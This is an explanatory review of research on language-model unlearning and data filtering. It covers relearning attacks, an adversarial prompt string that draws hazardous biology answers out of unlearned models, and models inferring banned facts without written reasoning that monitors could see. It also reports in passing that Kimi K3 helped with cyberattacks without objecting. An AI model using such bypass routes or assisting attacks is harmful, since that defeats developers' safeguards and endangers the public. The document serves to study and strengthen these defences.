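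### Retraining on some facts and testing on others

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test in which neither deduction nor teaching should be able to bring a fact back. They make a model unlearn a set of unrelated facts, retrain it on some of them, and test it on the rest. Since the retraining facts don't help the model deduce the test facts, a model that then gets the test facts right must have had them all along.

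The difficult part is finding independent facts that a model already knows. They used four collections:

- major events of the twentieth century and the years in which they happened;
- questions from MMLU, grouped so that different groups share little information;
- WMDP questions, after removing many that tested skills or relied on the same information as others;
- random birthdays for invented people, which they first had to teach the model.

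The researchers divided each collection into five parts of 157 questions, then retrained the model on four parts and tested it on the fifth. For MMLU, each part was a group of subjects. Most of the experiments used Llama 3 8B and three unlearning methods: RMU, training on incorrect answers, and gradient difference, which combines gradient ascent on the unwanted facts with ordinary training on facts to keep. Unlearning used plain sentences, while retraining and testing used multiple-choice questions. In the main results, unlearning lowered the model's accuracy on other material by no more than 5 percent.

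Deeb and Roger measured success by the recovery rate:

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining.

Dividing by the retrained original's score corrects for practice with the question format, which can help any model. For the three collections that the model had learned in its original training, the recovery rate was at least 88 percent with every method. If the retrained original answers 70 percent of the questions correctly, for example, a recovery rate of 88 percent means that the unlearned model answers 61.6 percent correctly after retraining. Since guessing would get 25 percent, the unlearned model then has about 81 percent of the original's above-chance accuracy.

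Making the unlearning stronger didn't help much. Even when RMU was so strong that accuracy fell to 25 percent on material the model was meant to keep, retraining still brought back most of the years.

This is strong evidence that the facts were hidden, but the design doesn't strictly rule out deduction. The facts only had to be independent of each other in practice, and a model might deduce them from other knowledge. The World Health Organization's founding in 1948, for example, can't be deduced from the years of other events, but it can be from a report on the organization's fiftieth anniversary in 1998. A model that had retained the anniversary could work out the year once retraining led it to attempt an answer. Deduction is unlikely to explain a recovery of 88 percent across three such different collections, particularly as the model was answering multiple-choice questions.

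The model could not have deduced the birthdays from its other knowledge, because they were random dates for invented people. Deeb and Roger also checked this by retraining a model that had never seen any of the birthdays in the same way. Its best accuracy on the test part was 31.2 percent, only a little above guessing. With RMU, the recovery rate for birthdays was still high, so RMU had clearly hidden them.

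With the other two methods, however, the recovery rate was below 35 percent, which is close to no recovery. If the original model gets 80 percent right, guessing alone gives a recovery rate of 25/80, or about 31 percent. So two methods seem to have worked on the collection with the best guarantee of independence. Deeb and Roger suspect that knowledge from a short extra round of training is shallow and easy to reverse, which would make tests on invented facts too optimistic about unlearning. They tried only one collection of this kind, so the explanation is uncertain.

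To check that the test can detect hidden knowledge, they built a model that was certain to contain some. They taught it birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then made it unlearn some of those birthdays by changing only the second half, which left the stored knowledge intact. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell to 35 percent, and retraining quickly brought it back to 83 percent.

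The test can still miss hidden knowledge if a method hid each fact in a different part of the model, because reviving some facts wouldn't revive the others. A high score after retraining therefore shows that the knowledge was there, but the test can't show that it is gone. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) applies the same test to a newer method, which lowers accuracy after retraining even when the models being compared score equally low beforehand. The method could be removing more knowledge or hiding it better.

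Deeb and Roger's definition of removal is stricter than any test. Let *Y* be the answer to a question, such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949, and let *U*(θ) be the weights after unlearning. Removal requires

*I*(*U*(θ), *Y*) = 0,

where *I* is mutual information, the amount that one thing reveals about another. In words, the weights should come out the same whichever year was correct, apart from chance variation in training. A model that avoids the right answer fails this standard. If gradient ascent makes 1948 much less likely than 1947 or 1949, anyone who knows about the unlearning can pick the year that the model avoids most. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) reports that gradient ascent and NPO do overshoot in this way, and end up far from a model retrained without the material.

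### When the test supplies the answer

Feng and colleagues argue that many relearning experiments can't distinguish old knowledge from new. They used Phi-1.5, a model released before the TOFU dataset existed, so it couldn't have known anything about the dataset's invented authors. After they trained it on 100, 200 or 500 multiple-choice questions about some of these authors, its accuracy on questions about others rose significantly, although facts about one invented person shouldn't help with another. The questions must have contained patterns that made the right option easier to spot. If an unlearned model had improved in the same way, researchers might have concluded that it still knew the answers.

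This seems to conflict with the result for Yoon and colleagues' never-taught model, which gained nothing from training on TOFU. The results probably differ because that model had to write an author's full name exactly, which no pattern in the questions would reveal, while Phi-1.5 only had to choose among four options.

The problem also affects attacks that use prompts instead of training. One such attack searches for a string of 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) that makes an unlearned model answer WMDP questions when placed before them. It reached an accuracy of nearly 55 percent on about 1,300 biology questions. Feng and colleagues calculate that storing that many answers takes about

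1,300 × 2 × 0.55 = 1,430 bits,

since a choice among four options takes 2 bits. A string of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can hold about 1,500 bits, so in principle the string could contain the answers itself. This shows only that there is room. The attackers built the string from fewer than ten questions, which makes it hard to see how the answers to the other 1,290 could have got into it.

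Their point about scoring is more damaging. With the attack string, accuracy was 53.9 percent when they took the letter to which the model gave the highest probability, but 26.3 percent when they checked the answer it wrote in its own words. Similarly, when models unlearned with NPO were trained further, their accuracy recovered when Feng and colleagues compared the probabilities of the letters, but much less when they compared the probabilities of the answers' text. Some models reported to have recovered knowledge may therefore have recovered only the ability to pick the right letter.

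Patterns in the questions could explain some of Deeb and Roger's result, but probably not all of it. They retrained and tested with multiple-choice questions, and the birthdays were the only facts for which they had a comparison with a model that was never taught them. Suppose that patterns in the questions could raise a never-taught model's accuracy from 25 to 45 percent, and that the original model scores 70 percent. The recovery rate would then be 64 percent with no hidden knowledge. To reach 88 percent, the patterns would have to raise the never-taught model's accuracy to 61.6 percent, which seems unlikely for questions about the years of unrelated events.

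An August 2026 experiment retrained six unlearned versions of Llama 3 8B on even less relevant text. It used school mathematics problems, which contain neither the answers to WMDP's biology questions nor any premises from which to deduce them. The version unlearned with RMU rose from 28.1 to 69.5 percent on those questions, close to the original model's 73.2 percent.

The same experiment also had null results. One theory is that unlearning hides knowledge behind the mechanism that makes a model refuse harmful requests. The experimenter could test this properly on only one of the six versions, which used a variant of RMU. Switching off the mechanism cut that model's refusals from 98 percent to zero, but its biology score didn't improve, so refusal wasn't what was hiding the knowledge in that model. Another intervention, which targeted the model's internal response to hazardous text, raised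 the scores of both RMU versions. But when the experimenter read a small sample of the newly correct answers, the model's reasoning supported the chosen option in only 40 to 47 percent of them.

Damage to a model's general abilities can also distort the results in either direction. In the mathematics experiment, a version unlearned with gradient difference rose from 26.4 to 54.1 percent on biology, but its MMLU score also rose, from 24.9 to 54.7 percent. The unlearning had broken the model, and the training partly repaired it. Other broken models don't recover, which makes them look secure. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) reports a relearning attack on 11 unlearned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The RMU version regained about 27 percentage points on WMDP, while versions whose general behavior had collapsed regained little.

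Sometimes further training brings back only the facts it contains. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) describes an attack that trained an unlearned model directly on some of the forgotten facts, and the model recovered little beyond them. We would expect this if the facts were gone and the attack taught some of them again, although very thorough hiding could produce the same result.

### Comparing with a model that never learned the fact

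The best way to settle a particular case is to give the same further training to two models, one that unlearned the fact and one that never learned it. Fazel, Maheri and Haddadi (2026), in *When Forgotten Facts Return*, define the difference as leakage:

leakage = (gain of the unlearned model) − (gain of the never-taught model).

The new text and deductions from the permitted facts should help both models about equally, so leakage estimates how much of the recovered knowledge had only been hidden.

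Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Distance Is Not Enough*, give the figures for such a comparison on TOFU. They measured how much of a forgotten answer a model can complete by itself. A score of 0.74 means that, on average, it needs only the first 26 percent of the answer to reproduce the rest. These are the results for a version of Llama 3.2 with a billion weights:

| Model | Before further training | After training on retained facts | After training on retained and forgotten facts |
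|---|---|---|---|
| Never taught | 0.064 | 0.063 | 0.071 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.086 | 0.284 | 0.401 |
| NPO | 0.126 | 0.215 | 0.331 |
| RMU | 0.105 | 0.412 | 0.742 |

The training text for the last column included the forgotten answers, yet one pass through it taught the never-taught model almost nothing. The same pass raised the RMU model from 0.105 to 0.742. By Fazel and colleagues' formula, the leakage is 0.637 − 0.007 = 0.630, or about 99 percent of the gain. So even a test that supplies the answers may revive old knowledge more than it teaches. The middle column is cleaner evidence, though, because an unlearned model might keep only faint traces of a fact that help it relearn the fact faster from text that contains it.

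The size of the effect varies. In a version of the model with three billion weights, training on retained facts alone raised RMU's score only from 0.054 to 0.123. The facts in these tests were invented and taught in a short extra round of training, so they may behave differently from hazardous knowledge that a model picked up from millions of documents.

If a model is small enough, researchers can check its weights directly. Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, trained tiny networks to recognize logical rules, such as "inputs 6, 10, 11 and 15 are all on". Anyone can read these rules off the weights. After unlearning one rule by gradient ascent or task vectors, they found its pattern in the weights almost unchanged. They then trained the networks on only the other rules. In the main experiment, the rules shared no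 inputs, so nothing about one could be deduced from another. Within 60 rounds, the unlearned rule returned in 46 percent of the networks unlearned by gradient ascent and 83 percent of those unlearned with task vectors. The weights moved back almost exactly along the path they had taken during unlearning.

Kodama and colleagues also trained new networks to copy the original on everything except the unwanted rule. Those networks had no trace of the rule's old pattern, and it never came back after training on the other rules. They still learned the rule when trained on examples of it.

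However, hidden knowledge doesn't always return. In an experiment in *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026), a model that had unlearned a secret did not recover it during 50 steps of training on background text from the same field. But a probe, a small program that reads a model's internal activity, could detect the secret perfectly, and training on the secret itself restored it in a single step. *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026) reports that, across several models and methods, attacks succeed more often when more of this residual knowledge remains. Developers could use such measurements to find hidden knowledge that one round of retraining had failed to restore.

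### Where deduction does appear

The clearest sign of deduction comes from systems much simpler than a language model. Fazel and colleagues studied knowledge-graph embeddings, which represent each person, place or thing as a list of numbers and use the lists to score how plausible a connection is. They deleted some facts, then continued training on other true facts, as a company would when its database grew. Even a model retrained from scratch without the deleted facts partly recovered them, because the remaining facts predicted them. We would expect this from the closure argument, although the inferences are statistical and not strict. The unlearned models recovered more of the deleted facts than the retrained model did, and only that excess counts as leakage.

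Image classifiers do something similar. In *Source-Free Class Relearning*, Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri (2026) made classifiers forget one category of picture, then tried to restore it by adjusting only the last layer, using artificial data and no pictures. Several unlearned models recovered the category, but only some recovered it better than a model that had never seen it. A network that has learned to tell other things apart may already have most of what it needs to recognize a new one, much as Shumailov and colleagues' model could rebuild the tiger from stripes, size and the concept of a cat. *UNO* (2025) makes the same comparison for image generators. Every unlearned model recovered less than the never-taught model on handwritten digits, but more on faces.

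Comparisons so far suggest that when unlearned knowledge returns in language models, it was mostly hidden rather than deduced. They don't show that deduction is unimportant, because most of them used facts chosen so that nobody could deduce them. They also used fairly small models and usually tested them without letting them reason in writing. The failure of Yoon and colleagues' never-taught model to connect an author with his birthplace may reflect those test conditions more than what a stronger model could work out.

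To measure how much of a recovery was deduction, a developer would need to compare three models. Suppose further training raises an unlearned model's accuracy on some forbidden facts by 32 percentage points, and a never-taught model's by 10. About 22 of the 32 points were hidden knowledge, and the other 10 were either deduced or taught by the new text. The third model should lack the forbidden facts and also a cut, a set of other facts without which it can't deduce the forbidden ones. If it gains 4 points from the same training, those 4 come from the new text, and the remaining 6 depended on premises that the never-taught model had and the third model didn't.

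All three models would need to be equally competent at everything else, since a broken model can't deduce much. They should answer in their own words, so that skill at multiple-choice tests doesn't count, and be allowed to reason at length first. The new text must not supply the missing premises, or the third model will be able to deduce the facts too. The never-taught model is the most expensive part, because a developer can get it only by filtering the training data and training again from the start.

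## Does it help if the fact was never in the training data?

If a model never learned a fact, later training can't uncover hidden knowledge of it. If a developer tries to filter every statement of a fact out of the training data and the model still states it, the model must have deduced it from the text it did read, learned it from documents the filter missed, been given it later, or, on a multiple-choice test, guessed it. This makes filtering a cleaner test of the closure argument than unlearning, where most of the knowledge that returned seems only to have been hidden.

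Suppose the developer removes every document that names Camila Flores as Wyatt Ross's mother. Two remaining documents, one about her marriage and one about Wyatt's father, still imply that she is. But a language model may not deduce this, because the two documents appear at different points in training, among millions of others, and nobody prompts it to compare them.

### Working out a city from distances

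In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of whether models can connect such documents. They made up a fact rather than filtering a real one out of a model's original training data. They then gave existing models further training on documents that implied the fact but never stated it, and asked the models about it.

In one task, the missing fact was that "City 50337" is Paris. Each document gave only the distance or compass direction between City 50337 and a known city. One said it was 16,900 km from Sydney. The known cities were all at least 2,000 km away, so that no nearby city would reveal the answer. The researchers also added small errors to the distances so that the model couldn't match them to figures it had memorized.

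With a globe, it is easy to locate the city from its distances to other cities. The distance from Sydney puts it on a circle around Sydney. The distance from a second city leaves at most two points, where the circles cross, and a third distance usually shows which one is right. Almost any three distances are enough, so a censor would have to delete nearly all of the roughly 5,000 documents about the city.

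Treutlein and colleagues trained ten copies of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on about 25,000 such documents, covering five hidden cities. They then asked for each city's name, without showing the models any of the documents or letting them reason in writing. On average, the models named the right city 56 percent of the time. The models could also use the inferred city to answer other questions. When asked which food people eat there, with foods from neighbouring countries as the wrong options, they gave the right food an average probability of 57 percent.

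The models probably worked out the city during training, not when they were asked. When the researchers put up to 200 of the documents into GPT-3.5's context, again without written reasoning, it essentially failed to identify the city. A model that can't work out the city from documents in its context is unlikely to have done so by recalling them. Inference during training is a problem for developers who monitor a model's written reasoning, because it never appears there.

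Another task used biased coins. Each document reported only the results of flips, and the models had to learn how often each coin landed heads. Telling a 70 percent coin from an 80 percent coin with reasonable confidence takes more than 100 flips. The probabilities given by 22 of 24 trained copies of GPT-3.5 were enough to identify which of the two coins each copy had seen. A filter that judges documents one at a time would miss the bias, since no single flip reveals it.

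The models also failed in many ways. The same copies of GPT-3.5 that could work out that the city was Paris estimated its distance from nearby cities poorly, although knowing the city is enough to determine those distances. In a third task, the models saw only the inputs and outputs of mathematical functions. They could often write down a simple function, such as *x* + 14 or even *x* + 883, but struggled with more complicated ones. When the documents mixed the outputs of two unnamed functions, GPT-3.5 did badly, though better than chance.

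Treutlein and colleagues concluded that the models of 2024 were unlikely to do this in cases that matter for safety, which would require much more complex inferences. They also gave the models unusually convenient evidence, with thousands of similarly formatted documents about the same few cities, whereas hints about a real hazardous fact would be scattered among unrelated text. But GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks where they compared the two, and both are now far behind the best models.

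### How far this kind of inference goes

Later work suggests that a model may be able to name Paris without using geometry to work out the location. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) examined what changes inside models in experiments of this type. In many cases, the extra training in effect added one fixed set of numbers to the model's internal activity, which steered it towards a general concept. Training might therefore steer a model towards "Paris" because that makes the distances easier to predict.

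The ban fails either way, but what else a model could infer depends on the mechanism. GPT-3.5 already had a concept of Paris, so training only had to connect a new name to it. A model that had never read a particular twenty-step laboratory procedure would have no existing concept of it to be steered towards, so it would have to assemble the steps.

*Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) looked at chains of facts, which are closer to Camila's case. For example, a model learns who someone's father is and who taught him as separate facts, then has to name the father's teacher. Small models trained from scratch could learn to answer such questions without writing out the steps. But as the number of steps increased, the amount of training data they needed grew exponentially and the number of layers they needed grew linearly.

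That gives some protection against a model that has to answer at once, but much less against one that reasons in writing, because it can first write down the father's name and then answer the easier question of who taught him. Most current models routinely reason this way, so tests that forbid written reasoning probably underestimate what a filtered model can deduce.

The premises also don't have to appear in the same round of training. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025), which studies inference from examples to their best explanation, reports that models can use facts stated in earlier training data to interpret examples they are given later. A developer might carefully filter the original training data, then release the model to a company that trains it further on its own records. If those records contain a missing premise, the model may combine it with facts from the original data.

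### Filtering out hazardous biology

The city and the coins were made up, but O'Brien and colleagues tested filtering on a subject that developers worry about: biology that could bear on biological weapons. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text per model. They used a language model to extract a list of key terms from about 24,000 documents on the subject. The stricter of their two filters dropped every document that contained at least two of the terms. The other used a classifier in the last stage of training to keep some of those documents that were harmless. The filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing needed for training.

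The researchers measured the effect with the biology questions from WMDP, but someone who knows no biology can get 46 percent of them right by always picking the longest answer. They therefore dropped questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model saw no list of options, and compared the probabilities it gave to each possible answer.

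On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. On the multiple-choice version, they scored lower than the unfiltered model but not as low as models treated with circuit breaking, an unlearning method that disrupts a model's internal activity on hazardous text. The filtered models showed no apparent loss of knowledge outside biology.

Further training distinguishes a model that lacks knowledge from one whose knowledge is only suppressed. O'Brien and colleagues trained the models on ordinary Wikipedia articles. This quickly undid the circuit breaking, but the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology didn't change. They then trained the filtered models directly on the documents about hazardous biology, for 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models treated with unlearning methods.

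This is a small amount of training in absolute terms, and each attack took only about 17 hours on two chips. O'Brien and colleagues expect good text to be harder to get than computing power. The WMDP questions and documents cost over $200,000 to create, and they are only a fairly harmless substitute for dangerous material.

If the answers followed from general biology in a few easy steps, the filtered models should have recovered some of them. They didn't, which is encouraging, but the evidence is limited because the models were weak and had no chance to reason in writing. The researchers had stopped training when the unfiltered model reached about 50 percent on WMDP.

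Many of the questions also ask what researchers found in a particular experiment, such as which mutations appeared in an infected animal. Somebody had to observe the result, because general principles don't determine it, just as the rules about parents and children don't determine whom Camila married. Filters work best on facts of this kind. If a filter removes the few papers that report such a fact, the closure argument gives no reason to expect the fact to return.

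Filtering training data works less well on behaviour than on facts. Other researchers have filtered out toxic text and found that the models were sometimes easier to provoke into harmful replies. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a scientific fact is precise and comes from a small number of documents, while a model can be rude without any precise knowledge. A developer can't prevent rudeness by removing a small set of premises.

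The researchers also tried teaching the models false biology, in addition to removing the real material. They had Anthropic's Claude rewrite the hazardous papers with errors and mixed the results into the last stage of training. This often raised the filtered models' test scores. The researchers suspect that the false papers taught the models the subject's vocabulary, which helped the models spot patterns in the test. Claude had also rewritten each paper separately, so the errors probably weren't consistent from one paper to the next.

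### When someone supplies the missing information

O'Brien and colleagues tested how well filtered models can use a fact they are given. They had Claude write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. A non-expert would find the questions hard without the abstract and trivial with it. The filtered models did well when the abstract was in the context.

Each abstract contained the answer, so this tested the model's reading. A test of deduction would give the model only a premise and leave it to work out the last step. A filter probably wouldn't help much there either, because it removes documents on one subject but not the ability to reason.

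Circuit breaking did stop the models from using the abstracts, so the two methods complement each other. But no combination of defences worked when the researchers both trained the model on hazardous text and supplied the abstracts.

O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right paper with a search engine gains little from a model that repeats it. That is reassuring if the paper states the dangerous fact. But a user may have only the premises, spread across five harmless papers, and not know how they fit together, and a good model can help by combining them.

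The same weakness is useful when the developer keeps the weights private. The developer could filter the training data, then give the model access to the removed papers only when it is working for vetted researchers.

### Documents that the filter misses

Filters discard some harmless documents and miss some hazardous ones. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that the classifier built by O'Brien and colleagues catches 98 percent of hazardous documents only at a setting where 44 percent of the documents it flags are hazardous. For every 100 documents it flags, it therefore discards 56 harmless ones and misses about one hazardous one. Because training collections contain hundreds of millions of documents, even this low miss rate can leave many hazardous documents in the data.

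Some of what gets through a filter is inside harmless text. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* notes that OpenAI trained GPT-2, an early language model, on English documents, some of which quoted French sentences, and users could get some basic French out of it.

The paper proposes filtering individual tokens. A classifier marks the medical tokens, with medicine standing in for a dangerous subject. During training, the model either learns nothing from predicting the marked tokens or sees a blank placeholder in their place. The researchers tested this on models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights.

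With the placeholder, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing. Removing whole documents was far less effective, with an equivalent figure of about 1/30. The filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. When they answered in their own words, they were sometimes fluent but completely wrong, and one described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. Filtering also slightly reduced their knowledge of biology, the nearest permitted subject.

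Filtering became more effective as the models grew, at least up to 1.8 billion weights. The researchers warn that the trend could reverse, because a much more capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few passages that slip through. When they deliberately corrupted some of the classifier's labels, even a small increase in errors made the filter noticeably worse.

Even a perfect classifier would not solve the whole problem. It would mark text about medicine, but the developer wants to remove text that makes the model better at medicine, and some of that text may not look medical. Similarly, premises often look unrelated to the banned fact. For example, a record of Camila's marriage doesn't mention Wyatt, so a filter that looks for statements about Wyatt's mother will keep it.

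Shilov and colleagues deal with missed documents differently, by reserving a small part of the model for the dangerous subject and deleting that part after training. In their main experiment, the subject was biology and the model had 254 million weights. In each layer, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 hidden units. Text labelled as biology could change only the reserved part. For some of the text on other subjects, they switched the reserved part off during training so that the rest of the model learned to work without it.

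The method's advantage is that once the reserved part has started to specialize, unlabelled dangerous text on the same subject mostly changes that part too. Shilov and colleagues measured this by trying to remove Spanish from a model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. They left 20 percent of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved part, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, less than 1 percent of the unlabelled amount.

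This probably helps much less with premises. Unlabelled Spanish resembles labelled Spanish, so the model handles it in the same place. An ordinary chemistry lesson may not resemble a text on nerve agents, even if the two share a premise. If so, the model would store the lesson elsewhere and keep it.

### Suppressing a subject during training

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combine filtering with a form of unlearning. They first remove the fifth of the text with the most strongly medical documents. After every 50 steps of ordinary training on the rest, they take one step of gradient ascent on some of the removed documents. They then measure how much medical text an attacker needs to make the model match an unfiltered one.

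Shilov and colleagues made the same kind of measurement for biology. The table gives the results of both experiments.

| Subject and model size | Method | Tokens needed to catch up with an unfiltered model |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, 254 million weights | RMU | 13 million |
| | Filtering biology | 85 million |
| | Filtering biology and related subjects | 92 million |
| | Reserving and deleting part of the model | 92 million |
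| Medicine, 1.03 billion weights | Filtering documents | 0.10 million |
| | Filtering documents, then RMU | 0.15 million |
| | Filtering tokens | 0.23 million |
| | DETER | 2.09 million |

Undoing DETER took about 20 times as much text as undoing document filtering alone. This ratio grew with model size, from 3 at 113 million weights. But 2.09 million tokens is still very little text, roughly 20 long books or 0.010 percent of the model's original training data. Reserving part of the model took seven times as much retraining to undo as RMU did, but only as much as the stricter filter.

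The two halves of the table differ too much to be measuring the same thing. Glarou and Jaggi tested how well a model predicts the text of medical papers, and their unfiltered model had learned from general educational web pages. A filtered model may be able to match it after a little training, by picking up the style of medical papers without learning much medicine. O'Brien and colleagues, whose models resisted 300 million tokens of further training, tested answers to questions. The ratios within each experiment are therefore more informative than the totals.

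Unlike filtering, DETER also isn't a clean test, because gradient ascent can hide knowledge. If a model trained with DETER recovers some medical knowledge, it may have learned it from documents the filter missed and then had it suppressed. Glarou and Jaggi saw something like this in a variant that shared certain running averages between the ordinary steps and the suppressing ones. It looked much worse at medicine at the end of training, but nearly all of the extra damage vanished within the first few steps of retraining.

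### A model that kept most of its hacking skill

The experiments so far used small models. In October 2026, the Chinese laboratory Moonshot tried something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model close to the best available. Baptista (2026) reported in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* that the laboratory announced it had reduced the model's hacking ability amid growing fears about AI-powered cyberattacks. According to Constantin, removing material on cyberattacks from training cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent.

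That is a small drop for a deliberate removal, though the model failed twice as often, on 19 percent of the test instead of 9.5. The previous model, Kimi K3, scored 33 percent. The new training would have added 57.5 points with the cyberattack material, and it still added 48 without it. So about five sixths of the improvement didn't depend on the material that Moonshot removed.

One explanation is that the model works out attacks from general programming knowledge. To break into a program, an attacker has to find a mistake in the code and work out what input will trigger it, which is nearly what a programmer does when fixing bugs. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot gave the new model much more reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error, across hundreds of types of task. A model that gets better at reading and testing code this way should also get better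 at attacking it.

The other explanation is that the removal was incomplete. Moonshot's filter may have missed some of the material. More importantly, Maier says K3.1 Pro is built on the same base as K3 and differs mostly in the later stages of training. If Moonshot removed the material only from those stages, the model still has whatever K3 learned about hacking from its original training data. Better general training could then have taught it to use that knowledge more effectively than K3 did.

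K3 did have some knowledge to build on. The British and American governments' AI testing institutes examined it in July 2026 for their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that K3 was well behind the leading American models at exploiting 41 flaws in the engine that runs code in the Chrome browser. But it did better than any earlier open-weight model, and it helped with attacks without objecting.

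General programming skill probably accounts for a good part of the 81 percent. A model can learn methods from material on cyberattacks, but the details of an attack depend on the program, and the model has to work those out from the code. The scores don't show whether it learned the methods it used from ordinary programming or from texts about hacking. To find out, Moonshot would have to remove the material from the original training data too, train a new base model from scratch, and give it the same later training. If that model also scored about 80 percent, a ban on hacking knowledge would have to cover much of programming.

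### Harm from harmless parts

Barez and colleagues predicted this difficulty in 2025. They distinguish knowledge, such as a particular fact, from a capability, which comes from combining many pieces of knowledge, often from different fields. A model that has lost all its examples of security exploits might reconstruct them from basic programming concepts, and one that has lost a method for making a dangerous chemical might find another. Each piece of knowledge could be harmless by itself, so a developer who checks the pieces one by one might find nothing to remove.

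They argued this without running an experiment. Their argument is a version of the closure argument, except that a capability can usually be derived in many more ways than a single fact, so blocking it requires a larger cut.

Leaving facts out of the training data also removes knowledge that has good uses. A programmer needs to know how attackers exploit a flaw in order to avoid writing one. Barez and colleagues warn that a model without this knowledge may miss security holes, including in the code it writes itself, and that a model may need some dangerous knowledge to recognize a dangerous request. Experiments with token filtering suggest that this last problem is manageable. A model trained on almost no medical text could still learn to refuse medical questions, apparently because it could distinguish familiar subjects from unfamiliar ones. But it was poor at distinguishing areas of medicine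 from each other, so a developer couldn't easily teach it to refuse questions about infectious disease and answer questions about neurology.

The argument applies more strongly to hacking than to biology. An AI looking for a way into a program can try an idea on a computer and see within seconds whether it worked, so it can produce missing information for itself. An AI that is missing the result of an experiment on a virus can't get it by thinking harder, because someone has to run the experiment or find the paper. This may partly explain why filtering left O'Brien and colleagues' models at chance on some tests but barely lowered Kimi's score, although the tests and the models were also very different.

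People have deduced a dangerous secret from public sources too. In 1964, the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory in Livermore, California, which designed nuclear weapons for the United States, began the Nth Country Experiment to find out whether a country without access to nuclear secrets could design a bomb. It hired young physicists with new doctorates who knew nothing about weapons design, and it allowed them only unclassified publications. By 1967 they had produced a design that the laboratory considered credible. They had no secret document to remember or copy, so removing every bomb design from the library would not have stopped them. But when they needed to test an idea, which a real country would have had to do itself, they described the test to the laboratory's experts, who told them how it would have turned out.
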